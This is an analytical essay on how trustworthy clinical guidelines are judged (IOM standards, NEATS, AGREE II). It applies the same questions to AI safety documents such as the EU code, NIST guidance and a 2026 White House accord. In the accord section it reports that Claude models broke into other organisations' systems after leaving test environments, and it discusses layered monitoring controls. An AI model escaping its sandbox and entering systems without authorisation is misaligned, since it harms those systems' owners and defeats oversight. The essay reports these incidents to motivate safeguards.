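In 2012 Kung and colleagues published a study comparing 130 guidelines with the Institute of Medicine's standards. They picked the guidelines at random from those in the National Guideline Clearinghouse, the main American database, in June 2011. They divided the standards into 25 requirements and checked 18 of them. The median guideline met eight of the 18, or 44 percent. Fewer than half of the guidelines gave any information about conflicts of interest. Among those that did, 71 percent of chairs and 91 percent of co-chairs had a conflict, although the standards would allow none.

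The Institute had published its standards only three months before that date, so hardly any of these panels could have followed them. The figures are a baseline for later comparisons. They varied little among guidelines published from 2006 to 2011, so guideline bodies don't seem to have been moving towards such standards on their own.

Later studies disagree about whether guidelines have improved. *Improvement evident, but still necessary in clinical practice guideline quality* (2017) pooled 25 studies that gave AGREE II scores for 415 guidelines published between 1992 and 2014. Scores rose significantly over the period, and appraisers recommended a larger share of the guidelines published after 2010. Mao and colleagues' rehabilitation guidelines also scored higher from 2021 onwards, except on applicability. Applicability is still a weak point in the newest appraisals. *Intraoperative peripheral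 intravenous complications in adults* (2026) gave two of the guidelines it relied on 33 and 29 percent for applicability. Part of the rise in scores may come from panels describing the same work more fully, since AGREE II scores depend mainly on the quality of reporting.

Hayawi, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *Screening for osteoporosis*, found no clear improvement across 33 guidelines from 2002 to 2016 on screening for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. They counted a standard as met if a guideline satisfied more than half of that standard's rules. The guidelines met an average of 4.18 of the eight standards. By their counts, the 17 guidelines published up to 2011 averaged 4.29 and the 16 later ones 4.06. Four guidelines met all eight, including an Australian one published in 2010, before the standards existed.

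The share of guidelines that met the standard on conflicts of interest rose from 41 to 69 percent, while the share that met the standard on systematic reviews fell from 82 to 50 percent. With so few guidelines, even changes this large could be due to chance, and only the fall came close to statistical significance.

Guidelines written in a hurry did much worse. *Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients* (Burns, Laird and colleagues, 2021) scored 32 guidelines on drug treatment for people in hospital with COVID-19. Only six described their search for evidence well. Doctors needed advice within weeks, which explains some of this, but careful work was still possible, since five guidelines did well on most items. Four of those five had a methodologist on the panel, compared with one of the other 27. Bram Rochwerg, who led two of the five,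 was one of the study's reviewers.

### Which standards guideline bodies miss

The table compares these two studies with the survey of American guideline staff in *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*. The survey column shows the share of 25 respondents who said a standard holds now and in the future, averaged over the standard's rules. The COVID-19 column shows the share of guidelines that scored at least 4 out of 5, or "yes", on the matching items.

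| Standard | Osteoporosis guidelines that met it | COVID-19 guidelines that met it | Staff who said it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | 61% | 56% (funding only) | 96% |
| 2. Conflicts of interest | 55% | 38% | 69% |
| 3. Panel | 27% | 63% (several disciplines), 16% (methodologist), 6% (patients' views) | 52% |
| 4. Systematic reviews | 67% | 16–19% | 66% |
| 5. Evidence and strength | 64% | 16–19% | 84% |
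| 6. Wording | 64% | 44% | 86% |
| 7. External review | 42% | 9% | 81% |
| 8. Updating | 39% | 6% | 73% |

Both sets of guidelines did badly on patient involvement, external review and updating. The scoring method makes the osteoporosis figure for panels look especially low. Two of the three rules in standard 3 concern patients and the public, so a panel without them was almost certain to fail, however many professions it included.

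Many guideline staff also doubt those rules. Only 40 percent said the rule on including patients still holds, the lowest share for any of the 20 rules. One respondent called patient representation vital but questioned whether patients need to appraise evidence, since their expertise is in living with the condition. That respondent would rather involve patients in framing questions and discussing outcomes.

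Most staff support the rules on updating, so disagreement can't explain the poor record of following them. A likelier reason is that updating requires someone to keep watching the literature for years.

Failing to update a guideline can harm patients even if the original work was sound. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives the example of a 2021 European guideline on heart failure. Very shortly after the panel's deadline for new evidence, trials showed with high certainty that a class of diabetes drugs reduces hospital admissions in one form of the disease. In February 2023 the guideline still didn't recommend these drugs.

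Some of these studies probably make guideline bodies look worse than they are. Hayawi and colleagues did not consult separately published documents unless the guideline pointed to them. In *Quality of undifferentiated chest pain evaluation and diagnosis guidelines*, a study of 30 guidelines, agreement between appraisers rose from 0.58 to 0.93 after they corrected for methods they had missed. If trained appraisers overlook descriptions of a panel's methods, a busy doctor probably will too, so guideline bodies have good reason to make these descriptions easy to find.

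### How NEATS turns the standards into ratings

The COVID-19 study used NEATS (the National Guideline Clearinghouse Extent of Adherence to Trustworthy Standards instrument). It came from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the renamed federal agency that had stopped writing guidelines in the 1990s and later ran the clearinghouse. *Developing and testing the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's National Guideline* (Jue, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) sets out its 15 items. Raters answer "yes" or "no" to three items, two of which also allow "unknown", and score the other 12 from 1 to 5.

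| Standard | NEATS items | How NEATS differs from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source of funding | Covers funding but not how the guideline body worked |
| 2 | Disclosure and management of financial conflicts | No limit on the number of members with conflicts and no bar on conflicted chairs |
| 3 | Several disciplines; a named methodologist; patients' views | Two relevant specialties are enough, and patients don't have to be on the panel |
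| 4 | Search; selection of studies; synthesis | Checks the description of the review, not every rule for systematic reviews |
| 5 | Certainty; benefits and harms; summary of evidence; strength | No item on differences of opinion |
| 6 | Specific and unambiguous recommendations | Accepts deliberate vagueness if the panel explains it |
| 7 | Review by outside groups | No item on public drafts or on records of the panel's replies |
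| 8 | Procedure for updating | Looks for a procedure, where standard 8.1 calls for dates |

Jue and colleagues admired the standards' ambition but wanted criteria that staff could apply to many guidelines. Some of their simplifications weaken the standards considerably. For example, nine of the 15 members of the invented knee panel had conflicts of interest, yet the panel could score 5 for conflicts if it disclosed them all and explained how it had limited their effect.

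NEATS is more detailed than AGREE II in some places. It has an item on whether the panel included a methodologist, and separate items for rating the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation. But it has no item on applicability, which is a whole domain in AGREE II.

Scores based on the Institute's standards can also conflict with AGREE II scores. Hayawi and colleagues set a threshold for high quality on each, and 11 osteoporosis guidelines passed both. Four more passed only on the Institute's standards. Two of those four met the standards on systematic reviews and on rating evidence but scored below 60 percent for rigour under AGREE II. The rigour domain includes external review and updating, and a search earns few points unless the guideline describes it in detail.

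Trained raters agreed well when they used NEATS, with a weighted kappa of 0.73 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Jue and colleagues report that between 80 and 100 percent of survey respondents thought each item was a good measure of the Institute's standards. These results don't show that guidelines with high scores give better advice.

In *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment*, Ghadimi, Guyatt and Brignardello-Petersen (2024) object that several items reward reporting instead of sound methods. In their example, a panel that searches one database with poor search terms, long before publication, would satisfy the original item if it described all this accurately. The example is slightly unfair because the original guidance mentions searching multiple databases, but raters looking only at the item's main criterion could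 easily give the panel full marks.

Ghadimi and colleagues reworded six items to cover whether the work was appropriate as well as whether the panel described it. They also merged overlapping items, which left ten, and wrote a series of questions for each item to guide the rater to a score. Each series starts with a key question, and a "no" or unclear answer to it gives the item the lowest rating. They consider four items critical: conflicts of interest, the selection of studies, the synthesis of the evidence and the strength of recommendations.

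The new version should catch more bad work, but it is harder to use because raters have to know what an adequate search looks like. It still covers only financial conflicts, and Ghadimi and colleagues had not formally validated it. They made the changes for a study, then still under way, of whether guidelines have become more trustworthy since 2011.

### The clearinghouse and its successors

For almost 20 years, the National Guideline Clearinghouse was the American organisation best placed to enforce standards, because guideline bodies wanted it to include their work. AHRQ created it in 1997 with the American Medical Association and the health insurers' association, and opened it to the public in January 1999, according to Medical Xpress' *National Guideline Clearinghouse offline due to funding cuts* (2018). By 2011 it held nearly 2,700 guidelines from more than 280 organisations.

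The clearinghouse published a standard summary of each guideline but did not judge its quality, and its entry requirements were minimal. The Institute of Medicine wanted it to remove guidelines that gave readers too little information to judge them, and to label the rest by how far they met the standards. The Institute did not want it to exclude every guideline that fell short, since doctors may have to rely on weaker guidance when nothing better exists. *Few clinical guideline panels follow financial-conflict standards* (2012) reported that some experts called for stricter vetting after Kung and colleagues' results came out.

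AHRQ tightened the entry criteria, using the Institute's new definition of a guideline, but the labels took much longer. In an April 2017 notice, AHRQ said that staff would score guidelines with NEATS and send each assessment to the guideline body for verification before posting it. The scores appeared that November, with the launch announced in ECRI Institute's *U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Launches New Clinical Guideline Assessment* (2017).

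Eight months later, on 16 July 2018, AHRQ shut down the clearinghouse because its federal funding had ended, although the site had about 200,000 visitors a month, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Explained* (2018). Jue and colleagues' article on NEATS, which was made for the clearinghouse, appeared the following year.

ECRI, the nonprofit contractor that had run the clearinghouse for AHRQ, opened one of two private successors, the ECRI Guidelines Trust, in November 2018. AAFP's *New Guidelines Trust Takes Place of AHRQ Clearinghouse* (2018) describes it as a free site with hundreds of guidelines and summaries, far fewer than the old database had held. By June 2026 ECRI had replaced the site with a notice that it was "temporarily unavailable" while the platform was under review, though guideline bodies could still submit documents.

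A new nonprofit, the Alliance for the Implementation of Clinical Practice Guidelines (AiCPG), announced the other successor, a "Guideline Clearinghouse 2.0", according to AJMC's *New organization says it is improving presentation of clinical guidelines*. AiCPG's *Submit Your Guidelines* requires a document to come from a medical or professional association or a federal agency, and its authors must be able to prove that they searched the literature systematically. The alliance also accepts "best practice" expert consensus statements, so its clearinghouse may include documents that are not guidelines under the Institute's definition.

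Germany's national register avoids this confusion by labelling documents by how their authors worked. The AWMF, the association of Germany's scientific medical societies, puts documents based on informal agreement among experts in class S1. Class S2k requires a representative panel and a formal consensus method, S2e requires a systematic review of the evidence, and S3 requires all three. An S1 document can still be useful, and readers who know the system can see from its label that it is not an S3 guideline.

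### Certifying the organisations

A register has to deal with guidelines one at a time, after their panels have finished. The Institute of Medicine considered two alternatives in *Development, Identification, and Evaluation of Trustworthy Clinical Practice Guidelines*, the last chapter of its report. A certifier could approve the plan for each guideline before work began, then briefly check the final draft. Or it could examine an organisation's procedures and, if they were good enough, treat everything the organisation published over the next few years as trustworthy.

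The Institute preferred certifying organisations because that would take the least work. It recommended that the US health secretary set up a body with public and private members to examine guideline organisations that requested certification. The body would judge only their procedures and would not endorse any treatment. The Institute hoped that a "seal of approval" would give these organisations a reason to improve and help readers choose guidelines quickly.

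However, good procedures don't guarantee that every guideline follows them. *Summary of the best evidence for non-surgical intervention in periodontitis* (2026) gave one guideline from NICE, the British body, 94 percent for editorial independence and another 38 percent. The appraisers may have missed something in NICE's separate policies, but if the lower score is fair, a certificate for the whole organisation would have hidden the difference. Approving each guideline's plan would offer more protection, but it would also mean more work for the certifier.

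The United States still has no such certifier. *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* describes the Institute's recommendations to federal agencies as "largely ineffective and/or unheeded", and one of its authors works for AHRQ. The guideline staff surveyed for the paper disagreed on whether certification should have rules.

The Institute's model was a British programme that NICE had begun in 2009. NICE's staff reviewed an applicant's procedures against criteria based on AGREE and consulted outside experts. An advisory committee then published a draft decision for public comment before making a final one. The process typically took six to eight months. Successful applicants could put NICE's mark on their guidance for three years, but NICE could withdraw the mark if they stopped following the approved procedures.

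NICE closed its accreditation programme in July 2024, when 54 organisations were accredited. In a paper for its board, NICE said the programme had achieved many of its initial aims but no longer met the needs of NICE or the people who use its guidance. The closure applied to existing holders as well as new applicants, and NICE linked it to changes in how it chooses its own topics. The programme ran for 15 years, so certification is practical, but it depended on one organisation's priorities, as the clearinghouse depended on one agency's budget.

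Since 2023 a research group has published annual rankings of Chinese guidelines using STAR, a tool that scores how scientific, transparent and applicable they are. Wang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Correspondence on “Needs Assessment for Updating Institute of Medicine Standards”*, present the rankings as support for certification. Guideline bodies don't have to apply to be ranked, so rankings can also expose weak ones that are unlikely to seek certification.

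Other checks cover only part of the problem. The journal that requires strict adherence to GRADE can reject a guideline, but a society can still publish it on its own website. The Guidelines International Network and McMaster University in Canada certify people through a training programme called INGUIDE. Trained methodologists should help, but the rest of the panel may not listen to them.

Without an outside check, a guideline body can cite a respected method without following it. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a European guideline on ultrasound in critically ill children that cited GRADE, the RAND/UCLA method and AGREE. Its panel said 28 of its 39 recommendations rested on moderate-quality evidence. But the guideline presented none of the evidence behind them and cited only seven randomised trials, all on one use of ultrasound.

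### Whether meeting the standards makes a difference

The Institute of Medicine assumed that doctors would be more likely to follow guidelines that met its standards, but it did not report whether they followed better-made guidelines more often. The studies it cites instead show how much guideline use varies. In one, Dutch general practitioners followed the recommendations of ten guidelines in 61 percent of the relevant situations. An analysis of 41 studies on mental health guidelines found that doctors followed them 27 percent of the time in before-and-after and cross-sectional studies, and 67 percent of the time in controlled trials.

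The Institute knew about this gap and asked AHRQ to pilot the standards, estimate their validity and reliability, and evaluate their effects on guidelines, care and patients' health. NEATS covered some of the reliability work, but the effect on patients is still an assumption.

The limited evidence on whether well-made guidelines give more consistent advice is discouraging. Hayawi and colleagues found that osteoporosis guidelines differed substantially on whether to estimate a patient's risk of fracture before or after scanning the bones. High-quality guidelines were no more consistent than poor ones, and the advice differed mostly by country or region. Guidelines from Canada, Australia and South Africa, which scored between 83 and 98 percent for rigour, recommended scanning first, as did a Greek guideline that scored 20 percent.

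The rigorous panels may still be right, because the best order may vary with a country's fracture rates and the data it has for estimating risk. But a doctor couldn't have predicted a guideline's advice from its score.

The COVID-19 guidelines allow a rough test of correctness, because trials later settled some of the questions. Seven of the 32 recommended hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, malaria drugs that large trials found did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. None of the five highest-scoring guidelines recommended them. That fits the theory behind the standards, but chance could easily explain it. If the seven were spread at random among the 32, any given five would include none of them about 26 percent of the time. Timing also mattered, since two groups that first recommended the drugs advised against them in later versions.

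Evidence on whether guidelines that meet the standards are overturned less often is mostly anecdotal. Eli Lilly funded the sepsis guidelines while it was marketing activated protein C, a drug that turned out not to reduce deaths and to increase bleeding. A panel without the company's money might have been more cautious, but the trials behind the guidelines might have persuaded it too. A proper test would follow many guidelines for years and compare how often later evidence overturned those that met the standards and those that didn't.

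None of these studies measured whether doctors or patients trust a guideline more when it meets the standards. The clearinghouse could have provided some evidence, for instance by comparing how often visitors opened guidelines with high and low NEATS scores, but it closed eight months after the scores appeared.

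## How AI safety best-practice documents are written now

Any organisation can publish safety advice for AI developers and call it best practice, much as any group of specialists could once publish its opinions as a clinical guideline. Readers can ask the same questions about both. They can ask who chose the authors, who paid, how the authors looked for evidence, who commented on the drafts and what became of the comments. The answers vary widely across four sources of advice:

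- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.
- The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance on stopping people from using powerful models to do serious harm. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.
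- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers fund, publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.
- The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, reviews the evidence on risks for governments and makes no recommendations.

| | EU code | NIST guidance | Frontier Model Forum reports | International AI Safety Report |
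|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups | US AI Safety Institute | The forum, with experts from its member companies | About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Who chose them | The EU's AI Office | The institute | The forum and its members | The UK government chose Bengio; governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel |
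| Who funded the work | The EU | The US government | Member companies | The UK government, which provides the secretariat |
| Main basis | The chairs' expertise, the AI Act and participants' comments | Existing practice and public comments | Members' experience | Published research |
| Who commented on drafts | About 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for AI developers | Anyone | Mainly member companies | The advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society |
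| Rating of certainty or strength | None | None | None | No recommendations to rate |
| Versions | Three drafts, then a final text in July 2025 | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | Separate reports on each subject | Interim report in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 |

None of these documents is a systematic review in the clinical sense, and none of the three that give advice is based on one. A company reading the EU code or NIST's guidance can't tell which measures researchers have tested and which are reasonable guesses. A search for evidence is possible even though the field is young and has few good studies. The pneumonia panel searched for studies of antibiotics in patients with viruses, found none, and reported that its advice came from experience.

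### Drafting the European code

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice that spell out the duties of companies offering general-purpose models. In July 2024 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, invited applications to help draw up the first code. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to AI developers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts.

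About 1,000 stakeholders eventually took part, including representatives of EU member states and observers from outside Europe. According to the European Commission, the participants were the eligible respondents to its call, so the mix depended heavily on who applied. A clinical guideline panel chosen this way would probably fail the Institute of Medicine's requirement for balance.

However, the participants were closer to external reviewers than to a panel, because they commented on the text but did not vote on it. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office had chosen them from independent experts who put themselves forward. It considered their expertise, experience and independence, and looked for a mix of countries and genders.

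Choosing independent experts deals with the most obvious conflict, a drafter who takes money from an AI company, but does less about attachment to ideas. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and he had argued publicly for stronger safety rules. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, so he has had a large part in both a major summary of the evidence and a major set of rules. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, he arguably had an intellectual conflict. He is also one of the most cited researchers in the field, and excluding everyone with a published view on AI risk would have left few qualified candidates. A clinical panel would ask him to explain his interests to the other members and would publish those interests.

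The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted quickly. A first consultation drew nearly 430 submissions, and the working groups began in October 2024. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and a second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed on 11 March 2025, and participants had 19 days, until 30 March, to submit written comments. The US Preventive Services Task Force usually allows four weeks for comments on a draft about a single preventive service.

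A large organisation could keep up with this pace, but a small charity with one policy officer would have struggled. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes how the nonprofit, which large technology companies founded, joined the plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts.

In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs say that communicating their "motivations and reasoning" was one of their central priorities at that stage. This is close to the Institute of Medicine's standard 5.1, under which a panel explains the reasoning behind each recommendation. But such an explanation doesn't replace the written record in standard 7.3, which would show what the chairs did with each comment and why.

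### Complaints about access and overreach

Civil society's most prominent complaint was that AI developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, made this complaint in April 2025 and objected especially to workshops that the AI Office ran for model providers.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists workshops and working groups as sources of the views in each draft. Other participants had more limited ways to respond. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* lists four: online polls during video meetings, an online form for questions, an online questionnaire, and a request to speak. Only ten people, selected in advance by the organisers, could speak at each meeting.

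According to MediaLaws, drafting paused after criticism of the third draft. Consultations with model providers followed, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act. If that account is complete, the companies the code would cover had the last substantial say before publication.

There are good reasons to talk to AI developers separately. They know which tests they can run before a release and how long those tests take, and they may not want to discuss security weaknesses in front of competitors and 1,000 other people. Specialists on a clinical panel can be indispensable for similar reasons. But NICE, the British guideline body, takes comments from device manufacturers during the same four weeks as comments from everyone else, and its committee sees which ones came from manufacturers. The EU could have kept its workshops and published a list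 of what each company asked for and what the chairs changed. Without that list, readers can tell that the companies had more access but not how much they gained from it.

Some AI developers complained that the code was too demanding, and Meta refused to sign it. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures going well beyond the AI Act. The claim that the measures exceed the Act is easier to test than most claims about AI safety, because a lawyer can compare each measure with the article it is meant to implement. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. That judgment carries some weight, but the Commission had organised the drafting and chosen the drafters. The judgment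 also doesn't settle whether every measure was legally necessary, because it concerns whether following the code is a suitable way to comply with the Act.

Meta's objection and the watchdogs' could both be right. Companies could have used privileged access to weaken parts of the code and still have ended up with measures that the Act doesn't require. Complaints from both sides are therefore poor evidence that the chairs found a fair compromise.

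### Who signed the code, and why

The code has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter is limited to the most powerful models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It criticised the rest as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as overreach.

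The companies' reasons for signing had little to do with how the code was made. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles the company had long supported. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Neither argued that the chairs had weighed the evidence well, which is what a doctor would want to know about a guideline.

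The code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it also has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which is mandatory. A company that refuses must show compliance by other means. A company may therefore have signed because it believes the measures work or because it wanted a simpler relationship with the regulator, and the list of signatories doesn't show which. xAI's choice is slightly more informative, because it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, presumably for a reason. But xAI may have found the safety chapter easy to follow, or close to what it was doing already.

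### NIST's two rounds of comment

NIST's guidance began with an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. The AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, both open to public comment. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary best practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security. Companies don't sign it, so it has no list of adopters like the EU code's.

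The title page of the second draft credits the institute as a whole. A clinical guideline that did only this would lose points on AGREE II's item about the panel. Federal ethics rules cover the finances of government staff, which gives readers some protection. But readers can't tell from those rules whether the people who wrote the advice on biological weapons included a biologist.

The institute handled comments better than it described the authors. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded to the first draft. NIST then listed the main changes in the second, including a new appendix on evaluating models. According to the NIST notice in the government's official journal, the institute also added two appendices that apply the guidelines to particular areas. Readers had about two months to comment on the second draft, roughly three times as long as participants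 in the EU process had for the third draft there.

A list of changes leaves out the requests that the institute refused. Readers can recover some of them because several commenters published their submissions. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on the first draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on the second draft in a letter, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that drew on four of the organization's reports. It had consulted a working group of 20 people, some from leading AI companies, for two of those reports.

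That detail affects any count of the independent commenters who supported a change, because AI developers can comment under their own names, through a trade association, and indirectly through research they helped shape. In this case the Institute for Security and Technology disclosed the connection, so NIST could take it into account. The Institute of Medicine's standards would not have required the disclosure, because they cover the interests of panel members but not those of reviewers.

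The most useful comment for this comparison came from SIIA, a trade association for software companies. SIIA pointed out that methods for measuring misuse risk are still limited, and asked the AI Safety Institute to give technical guidance where it existed and to label practices "aspirational" where it did not. It also objected that the draft treated all powerful models alike. The labeling proposal is sound, although SIIA's members would benefit from a label that made some of the advice easier to ignore. It would serve part of the purpose of a GRADE rating by separating advice that a company can carry out now from advice that nobody yet knows how to follow.

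An "aspirational" label would mark a practice as hard to carry out, but companies still wouldn't know how useful it is. They would learn more from GRADE's separate ratings for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. For example, NIST could strongly recommend testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, because the stakes are high, while giving a low rating to its certainty that the available tests predict real misuse.

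The guidance also had an unstable sponsor. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days after the second draft came out, and that June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Careful consultation did not protect the programme from politics, just as rigorous methods had not protected the federal agency's clinical guidelines in the 1990s.

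### An industry body and an evidence review

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum's technical reports describe how companies can assess dangerous capabilities, decide what level of risk is too high, and design safeguards. The forum can draw on engineers who have tested unreleased models, which neither NIST nor the EU's chairs could do to the same extent.

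The forum's work would fail the rules for clinical guidelines, though, because the companies that fund the advice also help to write it. They are also its intended readers, and a demanding recommendation could cost them money or delay a product. Strict advice may sometimes benefit them, since a large company can afford expensive tests that might keep smaller rivals out of the market. Either way, the members have a financial stake in what the forum recommends.

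The reports are most useful as evidence of what large AI developers consider workable. If several competitors endorse a test, a regulator can be fairly confident that companies can run it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the test is enough. The same was true of the chiropractors' Delphi survey on chiropractic care.

The International AI Safety Report avoids much of this difficulty by giving no advice. The UK government commissioned it after the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and Bengio and a team wrote the text. AI companies were among the reviewers of the drafts but did not control the content.

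Medicine divided the work in a similar way when the US agency stopped producing guidelines and paid for systematic reviews instead. A review that makes no recommendations provokes less opposition, and governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same summary of the research. But the arrangement only works if the people who write the advice use the review. No rule like standard 5.1 applies to the EU code, NIST's guidance or the forum's reports, so a company can't trace a given measure back to a finding in the International AI Safety Report.

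The report also falls short of a systematic review, so readers have to trust the writers' choice of studies. Deliberate cherry-picking seems unlikely with so many contributors from so many countries, but experts who share a view of the field could still overlook the same research. Still, expert writers can summarise a fast-moving field well, and a search protocol fixed in advance might miss important work that companies publish only on their websites.

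### The standards due by 31 January 2027

In the United States, AI developers are now writing standards for themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of protection:

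- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others.

The first layer includes making sure that models don't break into computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. In clinical terms, these disclosures are case reports. They show that the harm can happen, which is a good reason to act, but not which controls would prevent it.

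The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that came out of the meeting. (SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which is now part of it.)

| What each company has committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
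| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are in an odd order. Companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will apply. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. By then it could check whether the company has formed a team and hired an auditor, but it could hardly tell whether the new standards work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

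The companies themselves are responsible for the standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the signatories had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The most natural reading is that each of the six companies will write its own standards, which would leave them without a shared minimum. They may still produce a common text, because they also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

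Little about the process is public. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, and the White House announced the deadlines on X. Of the five commitments, the roadmap is the only one the companies have promised to announce. They haven't committed to releasing a public draft, taking comments from outsiders or publishing the finished standards, so a company could meet the January deadline with a document that only its own staff read.

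It will also have to work quickly. The deadline falls 59 days after the meeting that set it and about four months after the accord. The EU code took more than 11 months from the call for participants to the final text, and a conventional clinical guideline takes 18 to 24 months. Companies that already have internal rules could meet the deadline easily by writing them down. That might be useful, but the public would not learn from it whether the rules were good enough.

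The accord is equally vague about the auditors. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a company's controls and then gives those controls a favourable report. Schellman would probably gain business from stricter rules, as the article discloses, but her description of the gap fits the four layers as Mascellino reports them.

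Trump has defended the arrangement on grounds of expertise. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports his view that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. Defenders of specialist-led panels make a similar argument, which has some force. It is a reason to give company engineers a large part in drafting, but not a reason to keep everyone else from seeing the draft. The accord's external auditors also couldn't do their job if outsiders were unable to understand the models.

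The executives who signed gave broad reasons. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said innovation and safety did not conflict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. His remark is the most relevant to the January deadline, since it suggests that the companies have to set minimum standards while still debating what works. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

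The government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It is the closest thing in this process to an evidence review, but it may arrive too late for the standards. The task force has 120 days for its work. If that period began at the first meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the standards are due.

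The task force's aims may not all favor strict standards. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". It also aims to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Trump plans a separate ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could serve as an outside reviewer of the companies' standards if its members were independent and it saw the texts in time.

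The accord is one of at least two recent documents that AI developers helped to negotiate and then signed. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others agreed to ten principles for responsible development, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III had hosted a meeting. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted the text and that negotiations took about two months. Having an outsider draft the text is better than having companies write their own rules, but a text that needs the companies' signatures still can't require much more than they are willing to accept.

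## What comparable standards for AI safety documents would have to contain

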